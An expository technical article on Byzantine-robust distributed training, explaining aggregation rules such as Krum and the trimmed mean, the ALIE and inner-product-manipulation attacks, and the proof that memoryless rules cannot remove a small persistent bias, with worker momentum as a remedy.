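# Centered clipping and worker momentum against attacks spread over many training rounds

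## What a training server must withstand

Centered clipping with worker momentum is a defence for machine-learning training spread across many computers, some of which may be broken or hostile. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proposed it in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* to counter an attacker who adds an error in every round of training. Each error is too small to stand out in its round, but the errors add up.

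The wider subject is called Byzantine-robust learning. "Byzantine" comes from a computer science allegory about generals who must agree on a battle plan although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine machine may do anything, whether through a fault or malice.

### The training loop

Training a model means adjusting a long vector of parameters x to reduce a loss f(x), which measures the model's mistakes. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves x a short way in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so in practice a machine estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. These estimates are noisy but right on average, and training with them is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

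The distributed version splits the work between one server and n workers. In the usual form, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe, training runs in synchronous rounds. The server sends the current x to every worker. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own mini-batch and sends it back. The server then averages what it has received and takes a step of size η:

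x ← x − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

Averaging n independent noisy gradients divides the noise variance by n, which is a large part of the reason to use n workers.

The workers may be machines in one datacentre or other people's phones. In the second case, known as federated learning, the data stay on the owners' devices, and only gradients or updated parameters travel to the server. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give Google's keyboard app as an early trial and warn that an outside attacker can easily reprogram such devices and take full control of them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable connections can also produce wrong vectors without any attacker.

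### One bad vector is enough

Plain averaging has no protection against any of this. A single worker with access to the vectors the others have sent can make the server's average equal any vector U. It sends n·U minus the sum of the other vectors, where n is the number of workers, so the other vectors cancel when the server adds everything up.

If three honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, a fourth can make the average of all four values −5. The honest values sum to 3, so it sends 4 × (−5) − 3 = −23. The model then moves five times as far as the honest average of 1.0 would have moved it, and in the opposite direction.

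Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so changing the weights does not help. The server could give the bad worker a weight of zero only if it knew which worker was bad. Averaging a random subset of the vectors also fails in the model of Chen and colleagues, where the attacker knows everything, including the server's random draws, and can adjust its vector to the chosen subset.

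Discarding extremely large vectors would stop the −23 above, but not every attack. Yin and colleagues observe that a few Byzantine machines can significantly reduce performance even with moderate values, which are hard to detect.

### Rules that replace the average

The common remedy leaves the training loop alone and changes one line of it. In place of the average, the server applies an aggregation rule, a function that takes the n received vectors and returns one update direction. Four rules come up again and again:

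- The coordinate-wise median takes, in each coordinate separately, the middle one of the n values.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point whose summed distance to the n vectors is smallest.
- Krum returns the one received vector with the smallest summed squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of Byzantine workers the operator allows for.

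The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the input vectors. Squaring those distances would give the ordinary average. Without the square, a vector a thousand units away pulls on the result no harder than one a single unit away, which limits the influence of corrupted vectors. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses the geometric median in a federated system that works while the corrupted devices hold less than half of the total weight. The paper applies it to model parameters instead of gradients and calls the resulting algorithm RFA, for "Robust Federated Aggregation"; later papers often use "RFA" for the geometric median itself.

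Krum scores each vector by its distances to only its nearest neighbours, to prevent collusion. A simpler rule would pick the received vector closest to all the others, but two Byzantine workers can defeat it. One sends a vector so remote that it pulls the centre of the whole set away from the honest vectors, and the other sends that displaced centre, which the server picks. Counting only the nearest neighbours removes the remote vector from the sum of distances. Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum's guarantee for 2f + 2 < n. The server must compare every pair of vectors, so its work grows with n², compared with roughly n for the coordinate-wise median.

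These rules are old by the field's standards but still in use. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring vectors instead of returning only one. They also give what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

### The problem, stated exactly

Results about these rules depend heavily on what one assumes, so this section describes the problem as Karimireddy and colleagues formulated it.

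- The loss f is L-smooth, meaning ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two points x and y, and it has a finite lower bound.
- Each honest worker's gradient is independent of the others and unbiased, so that its expected value is ∇f(x), and its variance is at most σ²: E‖gᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ².
- At least (1 − δ)n of the workers are honest and follow the protocol. The rest are Byzantine and may send any message.
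- The Byzantine workers are omniscient, with access to everything the honest workers compute, but the same workers are Byzantine for the whole run.

The goal is to find a point x with E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε for a small chosen ε.

Smoothness keeps the gradient from changing abruptly, so a gradient computed at x remains fairly accurate a short step away from x. The larger L is, the shorter the safe step. A neural network's loss is not convex, so reaching its lowest point can't be guaranteed in general. The goal is therefore to find a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may be a minimum or a saddle point.

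The noise assumption gives every honest gradient the same expected value ∇f(x), which in effect means that all honest workers draw from the same data. This is realistic when one operator shuffles a dataset and distributes it among its own machines. It is much less realistic for phones, whose owners type different things, and the theory then needs another quantity for the differences between workers. However, the assumption limits only the variance of the noise, to at most σ². Some competing analyses put a hard cap on the size of the noise, which excludes even Gaussian noise.

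Assuming an omniscient attacker is deliberately pessimistic. Few real attackers can read every honest worker's gradient before sending their own, but a defence that holds against one who can will also hold against weaker ones. The server is reliable but has no clean dataset for checking suspicious vectors. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, call this the "blind" server setting and note that a trusted dataset is often unavailable in practice. An operator who does have one can use a different family of methods, which score each worker by how well its updates agree with the trusted data.

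The assumption that the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed deserves the most care from anyone planning a deployment. Chen and colleagues instead let the attacker take over different machines in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues need the assumption because their defence relies on each worker's past behaviour, which is no guide if the worker switches between honest and Byzantine from one round to the next. They acknowledge that an attacker might pose as someone else or as several workers at once, and suggest registering all participants beforehand.

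### When a rule counts as robust

A useful definition of robustness has to cover both how well the server resists attackers and how well it learns. Yin and colleagues mention a server that always outputs zero, whatever the workers send. No attacker can influence it, but it learns nothing. Classical robust statistics concentrated on how many bad points an estimator could take before its output became arbitrarily large, and paid less attention to how good the output was before that happened.

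The natural yardstick is the average of the honest vectors alone, which is what the server would compute if it knew whom to trust. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the received vectors, x̄ for the average of the honest ones and x̂ for the output of the rule. Suppose the honest vectors are independent and that any two of them satisfy E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ². The quantity ρ² is the spread of the honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator if, for every δ up to δmax (itself at most one half),

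E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²

Here δmax is the largest fraction of Byzantine workers the rule can tolerate, and c is a constant that measures how good its output is. A better rule has a larger δmax and a smaller c.

The permitted error is proportional to both δ and ρ², so it is zero when either is zero. If δ = 0, there are no Byzantine workers and the rule must return the exact average. If ρ = 0, all honest vectors are identical, and the server can get the exact answer by picking the vector that most workers sent, because honest workers are in the majority for any δ up to δmax.

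Several standard rules fail even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with an odd number of workers, all honest, each of which sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the coordinate-wise median and Krum can only return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi later showed, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), that averaging the vectors in small random groups and then applying the median or Krum to the group averages makes these rules satisfy a slightly stricter version of the definition. In that version, the operator has to supply δ but not ρ², which changes during training and can't be known in advance.

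The 2021 paper shows that no aggregation rule can avoid an error of order δρ². For example, 90 of 100 workers might send the number 0 and the other 10 send the number 10. All of them may be honest, with lopsided noise that makes one draw in ten come out at 10, in which case the true mean is 1. Or the ten may be attackers, in which case the right answer is 0. The server receives the same hundred numbers either way, so its output must be off by at least one half in one of the two cases. Adding workers in the same proportions doesn't change this. In the lopsided case, ρ² is 18 and δρ² is 1.8, while a server that answers 0 makes a squared error of 1, which is the same order of magnitude as δρ².

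The operator doesn't choose δ, and c has a lower bound, but the honest workers can reduce ρ² by bringing their vectors closer together. If they send independent raw gradients, each with variance at most σ², then ρ² is at most 2σ². Making each worker's mini-batch four times as large cuts σ² to a quarter, and the error that the definition permits falls by the same factor, with the same rule and the same number of attackers. Larger mini-batches take proportionally more computing time. The 2021 defence relies on a way to shrink ρ² that takes less computation.

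### Reading other papers' guarantees

Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) still use this definition almost unchanged in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, and call it "quite common". Many other recent papers use (f, κ)-robustness instead, so anyone comparing defences has to convert between the two. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines a rule as (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any subset of n − f of them, the squared distance between the rule's output and the subset's average is at most κ times the subset's average squared deviation from that average.

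This condition is stricter because it involves no expectation and must hold for every possible set of vectors. The average squared deviation from a mean is half the average squared distance over all pairs, so for honest vectors the expected value of this average is at most ρ²/2. The expected squared error of the rule is therefore at most κρ²/2. With δ = f/n, this is the bound c·δ·ρ² with c = κn/(2f).

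For 25 workers of which 5 are Byzantine, c is 2.5κ. Ruan and colleagues cite a lower bound on κ of f/(n − 2f) for every rule, which is one third here. For the same numbers, Bareilles and colleagues derive bounds that put Krum's κ between 1.5 and about 7.8, so Krum's worst case is at least 4.5 times as bad as the lower bound for every rule.

All of these guarantees limit the length of the error vector x̂ − x̄ in a single round, but not its direction. Over thousands of rounds, the errors might cancel or might all point the same way, so a bound on each error does not by itself determine how far their sum can move the model.

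## How small aligned biases add up

If each update to a one-parameter model has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the errors partly cancel, and their sum after t rounds has a standard deviation of σ√t. If an attacker adds the same bias b in every round, the biases don't cancel. They sum to bt, which exceeds σ√t after (σ/b)² rounds.

In any single round, noise hides a bias of 5% of σ because the noise is typically twenty times as large. After 400 rounds, the accumulated bias and the typical accumulated noise are both 20σ. After 10,000 rounds, the bias adds up to 500σ and the noise typically to 100σ. A more cautious attacker only has to wait longer, since a bias of 1% of σ matches the typical accumulated noise after 10,000 rounds.

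These sums ignore the honest gradients, which push x back toward the minimum once it has drifted away. These gradients grow with the distance, so the drift stops where they balance the bias. For the loss f(x) = μx²/2, whose gradient is μx, the parameter settles around −b/μ and the loss stays about b²/(2μ) above its minimum. Noise also makes x fluctuate around that point, with a standard deviation of roughly σ√(η/2μ). Reducing the step size η shrinks these fluctuations but not the displacement.

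With σ = 1, b = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, the displacement is 0.5. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the scatter is about 0.7, which hides the displacement. At η = 0.001, the scatter is 0.07, a seventh of the displacement. Operators usually lower the learning rate late in training to reduce noise, but this does not reduce the displacement the attacker causes.

### ALIE: a shift inside the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, designed an attack of this kind, usually shortened to ALIE. The Byzantine workers estimate the mean and the standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate, and then all send the mean shifted by z standard deviations. With ḡ for the honest mean and σ̂ for the vector of coordinate-wise standard deviations, each of them sends

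ḡ − z·σ̂

The original paper adds the shift and later papers subtract it. What matters is that the sign stays the same from round to round.

The multiplier z comes from a calculation about the median. A majority of n workers is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, so an attacker with f Byzantine workers is short of a majority by s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f. If s honest workers happen to have values even farther out than the shifted one, those workers and the Byzantine ones together outnumber the rest, and the median lands on the Byzantine value. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, the largest shift for which this is likely is

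z = max { z : Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f) }

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

For 25 workers a majority is 13. With 11 Byzantine workers, s is 2, the fraction is 12/14 ≈ 0.857, and z ≈ 1.07. With 5 Byzantine workers, s is 8, the fraction is 12/20 = 0.6, and z ≈ 0.25. The attack is about four times as strong per vector in the first case, so the meaning of a claim of robustness "against ALIE" depends on the z used. Karimireddy and colleagues report z ≈ 1.06 for an experiment with 5 attackers according to their main text and 11 according to their appendix; only 11 fits the formula. The first version of the ALIE paper printed a different fraction, (n − s)/n, which counts the Byzantine workers as part of the honest population. For the paper's own example of 24 attackers among 50 workers, that version gives a z of 1.75, while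 the later formula gives 1.43.

When the calculation holds, the median moves by zσ. The plain average moves by only f/n of that, which is 0.47σ with 11 attackers and 0.05σ with 5. Even a shift of 0.05σ matters if it repeats every round. The average of 20 honest gradients has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or about 0.22σ, so by the arithmetic above, the accumulated bias equals the accumulated noise after 20 rounds.

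Krum tends to return the attacker's vector whenever z is below 1, because the Byzantine vectors are then closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to each other. Let V be the variance of an honest vector, summed over all coordinates. The expected squared distance is 2V between two honest vectors and about (1 + z²)V between a Byzantine vector and an honest one. It is zero between two Byzantine vectors, because they are copies of each other.

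The attacker does not need the omniscience assumed in the formal problem. Baruch and colleagues argue that a representative group of corrupted workers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from its own data, because all workers draw from the same distribution.

### What the ALIE experiments found

Baruch and colleagues divided the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) among 51 workers. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When they made a fifth of the workers Byzantine and set z = 1, accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors and then takes their trimmed mean. These must be relative drops, since a network at 59.6% can't lose 66 percentage points, so accuracy under Krum was about 20%.

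Plain averaging did best, with a drop of 28%. It dilutes the shift among all the workers, whereas Krum applies it in full. A robust rule can therefore amplify a small attack. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because a single large vector ruins the average.

A second test measured how much shifted values reduce accuracy when there is no defence. When all the workers shifted their values by half a standard deviation, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4%, and at one standard deviation it fell to 20.9%. MNIST accuracy fell less, from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4% respectively. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to honest workers agreeing more closely on the easier task, which leaves the attacker less room to shift the values.

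Small biases can also plant a backdoor in a model. In one experiment, attackers controlled 12 of 51 workers and kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Their backdoor was meant to make the model assign any CIFAR-10 image with a bright square in its upper left corner to one chosen class. It worked on more than 80% of such images under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean.

The main experiments used stronger shifts than the formula allows. The CIFAR-10 test used z = 1 with 10 attackers among 51 workers, for which the later formula gives about 0.28. The MNIST test used 1.5 with 12 attackers, for which the formula gives 0.36. These runs show that the rules fail at shifts of one standard deviation or more, but they are weaker evidence about the mildest version of the attack. In the reviews NeurIPS published for *A Little Is Enough* (2019), one referee called the experiments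 oversimplified. Another noted that the paper did not state whether the 12 corrupted workers in the tests had access to the honest workers' data.

The first of these referees also asked about DRACO, a defence in which workers compute redundant gradients and the server uses the redundancy to correct errors. DRACO makes no assumption about the attack, so attackers gain nothing by keeping their gradients within the spread of the honest ones. However, Karimireddy and colleagues consider such schemes suitable only where the operator fully controls the workers, as in a datacentre, and therefore not for federated learning.

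### IPM: turning the update around

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, started from the observation that a short step reduces the loss only if it goes in roughly the right direction. For an L-smooth loss and a server that moves by −ηu,

f(x − ηu) ≤ f(x) − η⟨∇f(x), u⟩ + (L/2)η²‖u‖²

The last term is negligible for small η, so progress depends on the inner product ⟨∇f(x), u⟩, which is positive when the aggregate u and the true gradient are less than 90 degrees apart. Xie and colleagues require it to be at least zero so that the loss does not rise in expectation, but progress requires it to be positive.

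Even when the distance between the aggregate u and the honest mean is bounded, u can point backwards if the error the bound allows is longer than the true gradient. This can happen near the end of training, when the gradient becomes short but the noise, and with it the allowed error, stays about the same size.

In inner-product manipulation (IPM), every Byzantine worker sends −ε·ḡ, the honest mean reversed and scaled by ε. Plain averaging withstands this unless the attackers are numerous or ε is large, because the average becomes (1 − δ(1 + ε))·ḡ. With 11 attackers among 25 workers (δ = 0.44) and ε = 0.1, the average is 0.52·ḡ, which is about half the size of the honest mean but points in the same direction. Krum can do much worse. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine values of −0.1. The honest mean is about 0.22,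 but Krum returns −0.1 because it picks the value closest to its nearest neighbors, and each Byzantine value has two identical copies and the two smallest honest values nearby.

They proved a version of this for vectors under demanding conditions. At ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 884 honest workers. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the attack also worked in experiments with 14 honest workers.

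The coordinate-wise median has a different weakness. When attackers are one short of a majority, they can send large values on the wrong side of zero and make the median return the most extreme honest value on that side. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, the theorem shows that they can reverse the expected direction once every coordinate of the true gradient is below 0.29σ, where σ is a lower bound on the honest standard deviation in each coordinate.

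Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and averaged each result over 10 runs. They began the attack after training had made some progress. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at small ε but withstood ε = 10. With 12 attackers, the median failed at every positive ε they tried, and training stopped making progress even at ε = 0, where the attackers send only zeros. In both cases, just under half of the workers were Byzantine, which few operators would expect.

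In every round of these experiments, a new random subset of workers was Byzantine. The damage therefore did not depend on the same machines attacking throughout, as long as some worker pushed against the gradient in each round.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both ALIE and IPM as the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector, which is −σ̂ for ALIE and −ḡ for IPM. In that notation, a multiplier of 1.1 for IPM corresponds to ε = 0.1, so attack strengths in different papers are not directly comparable. The two attacks also accumulate differently, because IPM opposes the current gradient in each round, while ALIE pushes along the standard deviations regardless of the gradient's direction.

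### Evidence that the alignment does the damage

ALIE does not aim at anything, so it is not obvious that it should work. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, observe that its shift is often at right angles to the honest update. They attribute the attack's strength to consistency over time and test this in two ways.

Özfatura and colleagues first measured the angle between the shifts in successive rounds. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. They averaged it over 6,250 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, with the data distributed evenly among the workers. They then repeated the measurement with worker momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its gradients and β is the weight on past gradients.

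| Momentum β | Cosine similarity of successive ALIE shifts |
|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

ALIE's shifts can never point in opposing directions, however many rounds separate them, because standard deviations are never negative and every coordinate of the shift therefore keeps the same sign throughout. The attacker doesn't need to plan ahead or remember what it sent before to get this alignment. Similarity between neighbouring rounds would not by itself guarantee alignment over a whole run. If a vector turned in a fresh random direction each round, with a similarity of 0.94 from one round to the next, its similarity to its starting direction would fall to about 0.5 after 11 rounds and close to zero after 100.

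The values in the table rise with β because successive running averages share most of their contents, which makes their standard deviations similar. The table measures only the direction of the shift. Momentum also makes the honest standard deviations smaller, which shortens the shift, so the rise doesn't mean that momentum helps the attacker overall.

In the more telling test, Özfatura and colleagues ran ALIE against the trimmed mean, which the standard attack is known to defeat, but had the attackers add z·σ̂ in even rounds and subtract it in odd ones. Training converged normally. In any one round, the alternating attack is as strong as the standard one, with the same number of attackers at the same distance from the honest mean. But its shifts nearly cancel over two rounds, so the total displacement never grows much beyond a single step.

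This is direct evidence for the drift explanation, because the two versions of the attack can't be told apart by their size in a single round. The evidence covers one aggregation rule and one attack, and Özfatura and colleagues present it as a pair of training curves. They then used the same principle in a stronger attack on centered clipping, called relocated orthogonal perturbation. Karimireddy and colleagues used the principle to prove an impossibility theorem for rules without memory.

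### What the operator sees

An operator who inspects the incoming vectors during an ALIE attack finds no outliers among the attackers. With 5 attackers out of 25 workers and z = 0.25, a Byzantine vector is about a quarter as far from the mean as a typical honest vector, so ranking workers by distance makes the attackers look the least suspicious.

In a typical coordinate, 8 honest values lie beyond the Byzantine ones and 12 lie on the other side. The trimmed mean drops the 5 largest and 5 smallest values, all of which come from honest workers. An operator who looked for attackers in a log of discarded values would therefore suspect the wrong machines. The Byzantine values now make up 5 of the remaining 15, so their share has risen from a fifth to a third.

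In the textbook version of the attack, all the attackers send the same vector. A check for duplicates would catch them, as would a check for workers suspiciously close to the mean. A Byzantine worker can easily evade both checks by computing its own honest gradient and adding the shift to it. At z = 0.25, this puts it only about 3% farther from the mean than an honest worker typically is.

During such an attack, operators see accuracy fall slowly or level off too low. A poor learning rate, a model that is too small or a hard dataset can produce the same curve. Operators who have trained the same model before may notice that something is wrong, but those working on a new task have no earlier run to compare it with. Even operators who correctly suspect an attack can't tell from the accuracy curve which workers are responsible.

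Per-round tests miss the attack because the attacker's deviation in each round is smaller than the noise among honest workers. If the server instead averages each worker's deviations over t rounds, an honest worker's average shrinks to about σ/√t in each coordinate, while the average for a worker that sends the ALIE vector stays at zσ. At z = 0.25, the two are equal after 16 rounds, and the attacker's is five times as large after 400.

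## Why rules that use only the current round cannot converge

A server that averages each worker's deviations over several hundred rounds can expose an ALIE attacker. The aggregation rules described so far do not do this because they keep no record of what each worker sent in earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any rule without such a record, there is a training problem on which its expected error stays above a level proportional to δσ²/μ, where μ is the curvature of the loss.

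### One round already leaves an error

Theorem III of the 2021 paper limits what any rule can achieve in a single round. Its proof follows the same pattern as the earlier example in which ten of 100 workers send the number 10. In one case, all workers are honest and each sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is ρ√δ/2. In the other, honest workers always send 0 and attackers send all the ρ/√δ values, so the true mean is 0.

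There are at most δn attackers, so they can copy the all-honest case only when it produces no more than δn large values. It produces δn/2 on average, so by Markov's inequality it produces more than δn at most half of the time, and the attackers can copy it at least half of the time. The squared distance between the two true means is δρ²/4. The printed theorem gives a lower bound of δρ² on the error, but this proof supports only the order of magnitude, because a server that answers halfway between the two means has a squared error of δρ²/16 in either case.

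Honest gradients with variance σ² have a spread ρ² of at most 2σ², so an attacker can hide a bias b of order σ√δ in a single round. Repeating this bias in every round permanently displaces the parameter and leaves an excess loss of b²/(2μ), which is of order δσ²/μ. This argument is only a sketch, because an imitation that fails in up to half of all rounds would soon reveal the attackers, and a server might use earlier rounds without tracking individual workers. The full theorem covers both cases.

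### The theorem and its proof

A table can hold all the gradients of a training run, with one row per round and one column per worker. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the entries within each row, independently of the other rows, does not change its output. After such a shuffle, a column no longer holds the gradients of a single worker.

Theorem II concerns any permutation-invariant algorithm that runs for t rounds with δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), where log is the natural logarithm. For every μ > 0, there is a μ-strongly convex problem, meaning one whose curvature is at least μ everywhere, on which the algorithm's output x̃ satisfies

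E f(x̃) − f(x*) ≥ Ω(δσ²/μ)

Here x* is the minimum, and Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The problem meets all the assumptions of the formal setup, including that the variance of honest gradients is at most σ² and that the set of Byzantine workers is fixed.

The proof constructs two one-dimensional problems that look the same to the server but have different minima. One numerical example has 205 workers, up to 41 of them Byzantine (δ = 0.2), with σ = 1, μ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds.

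In the all-honest problem, the loss is μx²/2 − Gx, with its minimum at G/μ. A worker's gradient is μx − σ/√q with a small probability q, and μx otherwise. Its average is μx − σ√q, so it matches the true gradient when G = σ√q. Its variance is σ²(1 − q), which is within the limit of σ². The proof sets q = δ/6. In the example, one gradient in 30 is 5.48 lower than the others, G is 0.183, and the minimum is at 1.83.

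In the forged problem, the loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0, and honest workers send μx without noise. In each round, the attackers draw C from the distribution of the count of rare gradients in the all-honest problem. Then C of them send μx − σ/√q, and the others send μx.

In both problems, the server receives C copies of one value and n − C copies of another. Changing x doesn't help the server tell the problems apart, because it shifts all the gradients equally in both. The imitation fails only if, in some round, C exceeds δn, the number of available attackers.

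The average count is nq, or 6.8 in the example, and the proof uses Chernoff's bound to limit how far a single round can exceed it:

Pr[C > (1 + γ)nq] ≤ exp(−γnq/2) for γ ≥ 2

If γ is chosen so that the exponent is at least 1 + log t in size, this probability is less than 1/(2t). By the union bound, which adds the probabilities for the t rounds, the chance that the count exceeds the threshold in at least one round is below one half. The condition δn ≥ 4(1 + log t) keeps the threshold within δn. In the example, the threshold is about 27, below the 41 available attackers.

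The attackers can therefore imitate the all-honest problem for the entire run with a probability of at least one half. A permutation-invariant algorithm then produces the same output for both problems, so it must be wrong on at least one of them. The table gives the excess loss in the example at three points where the server might settle.

| Server settles at | All workers honest | 41 attackers forging |
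|---|---|---|
| 0 (coordinate-wise median) | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.91 (halfway) | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 1.83 (plain average) | 0 | 0.167 |

Taking the median amounts to assuming that every rare gradient is forged, and averaging amounts to assuming that every one is honest. The point halfway between the two minima has the smallest worst-case loss, G²/(8μ) = δσ²/(48μ). The proof uses a one-half chance that the imitation succeeds, which halves the guaranteed expected loss. In the example, δσ²/μ is 2, so the loss before halving is about 0.042. This figure is accurate there because more than 41 rare gradients in one round are very unlikely. The Ω in the theorem therefore hides a factor of about 50. The paper's proof ends with a gap of δσ²/(6μ), or 0.33, which is μ times the squared distance between the two minima and not a loss that the server must incur.

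The appendix also contains two small errors that don't affect the result. It prints (1 + γ)nq ≥ δn where the sign should be ≤, and it gives the forged gradient as μx − σ/√δ instead of μx − σ/√q.

A server that uses the median in case 20% of workers are attackers has an excess loss of 0.167 even when every worker is honest (first row of the table). Adding workers doesn't reduce this loss. With the same δ, more workers make the imitation easier to sustain, because the number of rare gradients varies less relative to its average.

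### Which kinds of memory escape the bound

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a memoryless rule is permutation-invariant because a worker's number carries no information within a single round. This conclusion also requires the rule to treat all workers alike, since a rule that always gave worker 3 double weight would be memoryless but not permutation-invariant. A server with no records, however, has no basis for such a preference. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan are all permutation-invariant.

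A server can also use information from past rounds and still be permutation-invariant. With server momentum, the server keeps a running average of its past aggregates and moves x along that average. Shuffling the gradients within a round doesn't change that round's aggregate, so it doesn't change the running average either. Server momentum smooths out noise that varies from round to round, but it doesn't remove a constant bias b, because the running average of b is b.

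Centered clipping on its own has the same limitation. It shortens each vector's distance from a centre v to at most a radius τ, then averages the results. By default, v is the previous round's aggregate, so the rule does use history, but only history that shuffling leaves unchanged. Consistent with the theory, centered clipping and the other aggregation rules tested all lost significant accuracy when Karimireddy and colleagues ran ALIE against them on CIFAR-10 without worker momentum. Their ICML slides report drops of 20 to 60% under ALIE on MNIST.

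Worker momentum is different because each worker averages its own gradients over many rounds and sends the average to the server. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) also distinguishes momentum that workers compute from momentum that the server applies after aggregation. If someone shuffled the gradients among workers in every round, each running average would mix gradients from many workers, and the server would receive different vectors. The server's rule can remain memoryless because the workers' averages already include gradients from earlier rounds.

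| Method | What it remembers | Does the bound apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | Nothing | Yes |
| Server momentum | Past aggregates | Yes |
| Clipping around the previous aggregate | The last aggregate | Yes |
| Worker momentum | Each worker's past gradients | No |
| Reputation scores | Each worker's past behaviour | No |

The two problems from the proof show what this kind of memory adds. Suppose every worker reports its average gradient over 300 rounds, after subtracting the part μx that all gradients share. In the forged problem, all 164 honest workers report exactly 0. In the all-honest problem, each worker has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of drawing no rare gradients in 300 rounds, so almost none of the 205 workers would report 0. The 41 attackers therefore cannot hide the difference between the two problems, whatever they send.

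If the attackers could change places with honest workers in every round, shuffling would not affect the forged problem, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the bound would then apply to every algorithm. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows worker momentum failing in this way.

A method outside the theorem's scope can still be unsafe. If workers send running averages and the server simply averages them, a single huge vector can ruin the update. Leaving the theorem's scope does remove one obstacle, because noise alone doesn't force a permanent error on every algorithm. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates the error that remains after unlimited computation from the error that more gradients can remove. Its lower bound on the permanent error is proportional to ζ, which measures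 how far the honest workers' true gradients differ because their data differ. This bound is zero when all honest workers draw from the same data. The noise σ affects only the number of gradients an algorithm needs.

Attackers still slow down an algorithm that tracks workers. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) proves a lower bound for every algorithm, with or without memory, on strongly convex problems. As Shi and colleagues state it, each worker must compute at least on the order of δ²σ²/ε² + σ²/(nε²) gradients to reach a gradient of length ε. The shortest gradient that an algorithm can guarantee therefore halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, whereas in Theorem II it stops shrinking.

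### A floor, not divergence

According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, time-coupled attacks eventually lead to "divergence", but Theorem II proves only that the error has a floor. This floor rises as the loss becomes flatter, but not with the number of rounds if μ is fixed. At μ = 0.01, the minima in the example are 18.3 apart, and the halfway point has an excess loss of 0.42, ten times as much as before. The theorem as worded allows μ = 0, but the all-honest loss would then be −Gx, which has no lower bound and so breaks one of the paper's assumptions.

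The theorem rules out only accuracies finer than the error floor, so it doesn't establish whether a particular rule is good enough for an operator who can accept a larger error. Later papers also state the result in stronger terms. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) states that permutation-invariant algorithms fail to reach "any predefined accuracy", even if all honest workers have the same loss function. The part about the loss function is correct, since honest workers share one in each of the proof's two problems.

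For neural networks, the usual target is a small squared gradient. At the halfway point, the squared gradient is G²/4 = δσ²/24 in both problems, or about 0.008 in the example. It therefore also has a lower bound of order δσ², which does not depend on the curvature μ. Both quadratics are smooth, so any guarantee for all smooth losses would have to hold for them.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and its proof uses the most difficult noise that the variance limit allows. In the proof, most honest gradients are identical, and a few lie more than five standard deviations away. If an operator knew that the noise was Gaussian, gradients that far out would stand out, and attackers would be limited to a smaller bias. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the error on any given image or language task. The evidence that attacks harm ordinary training comes from the ALIE and IPM experiments.

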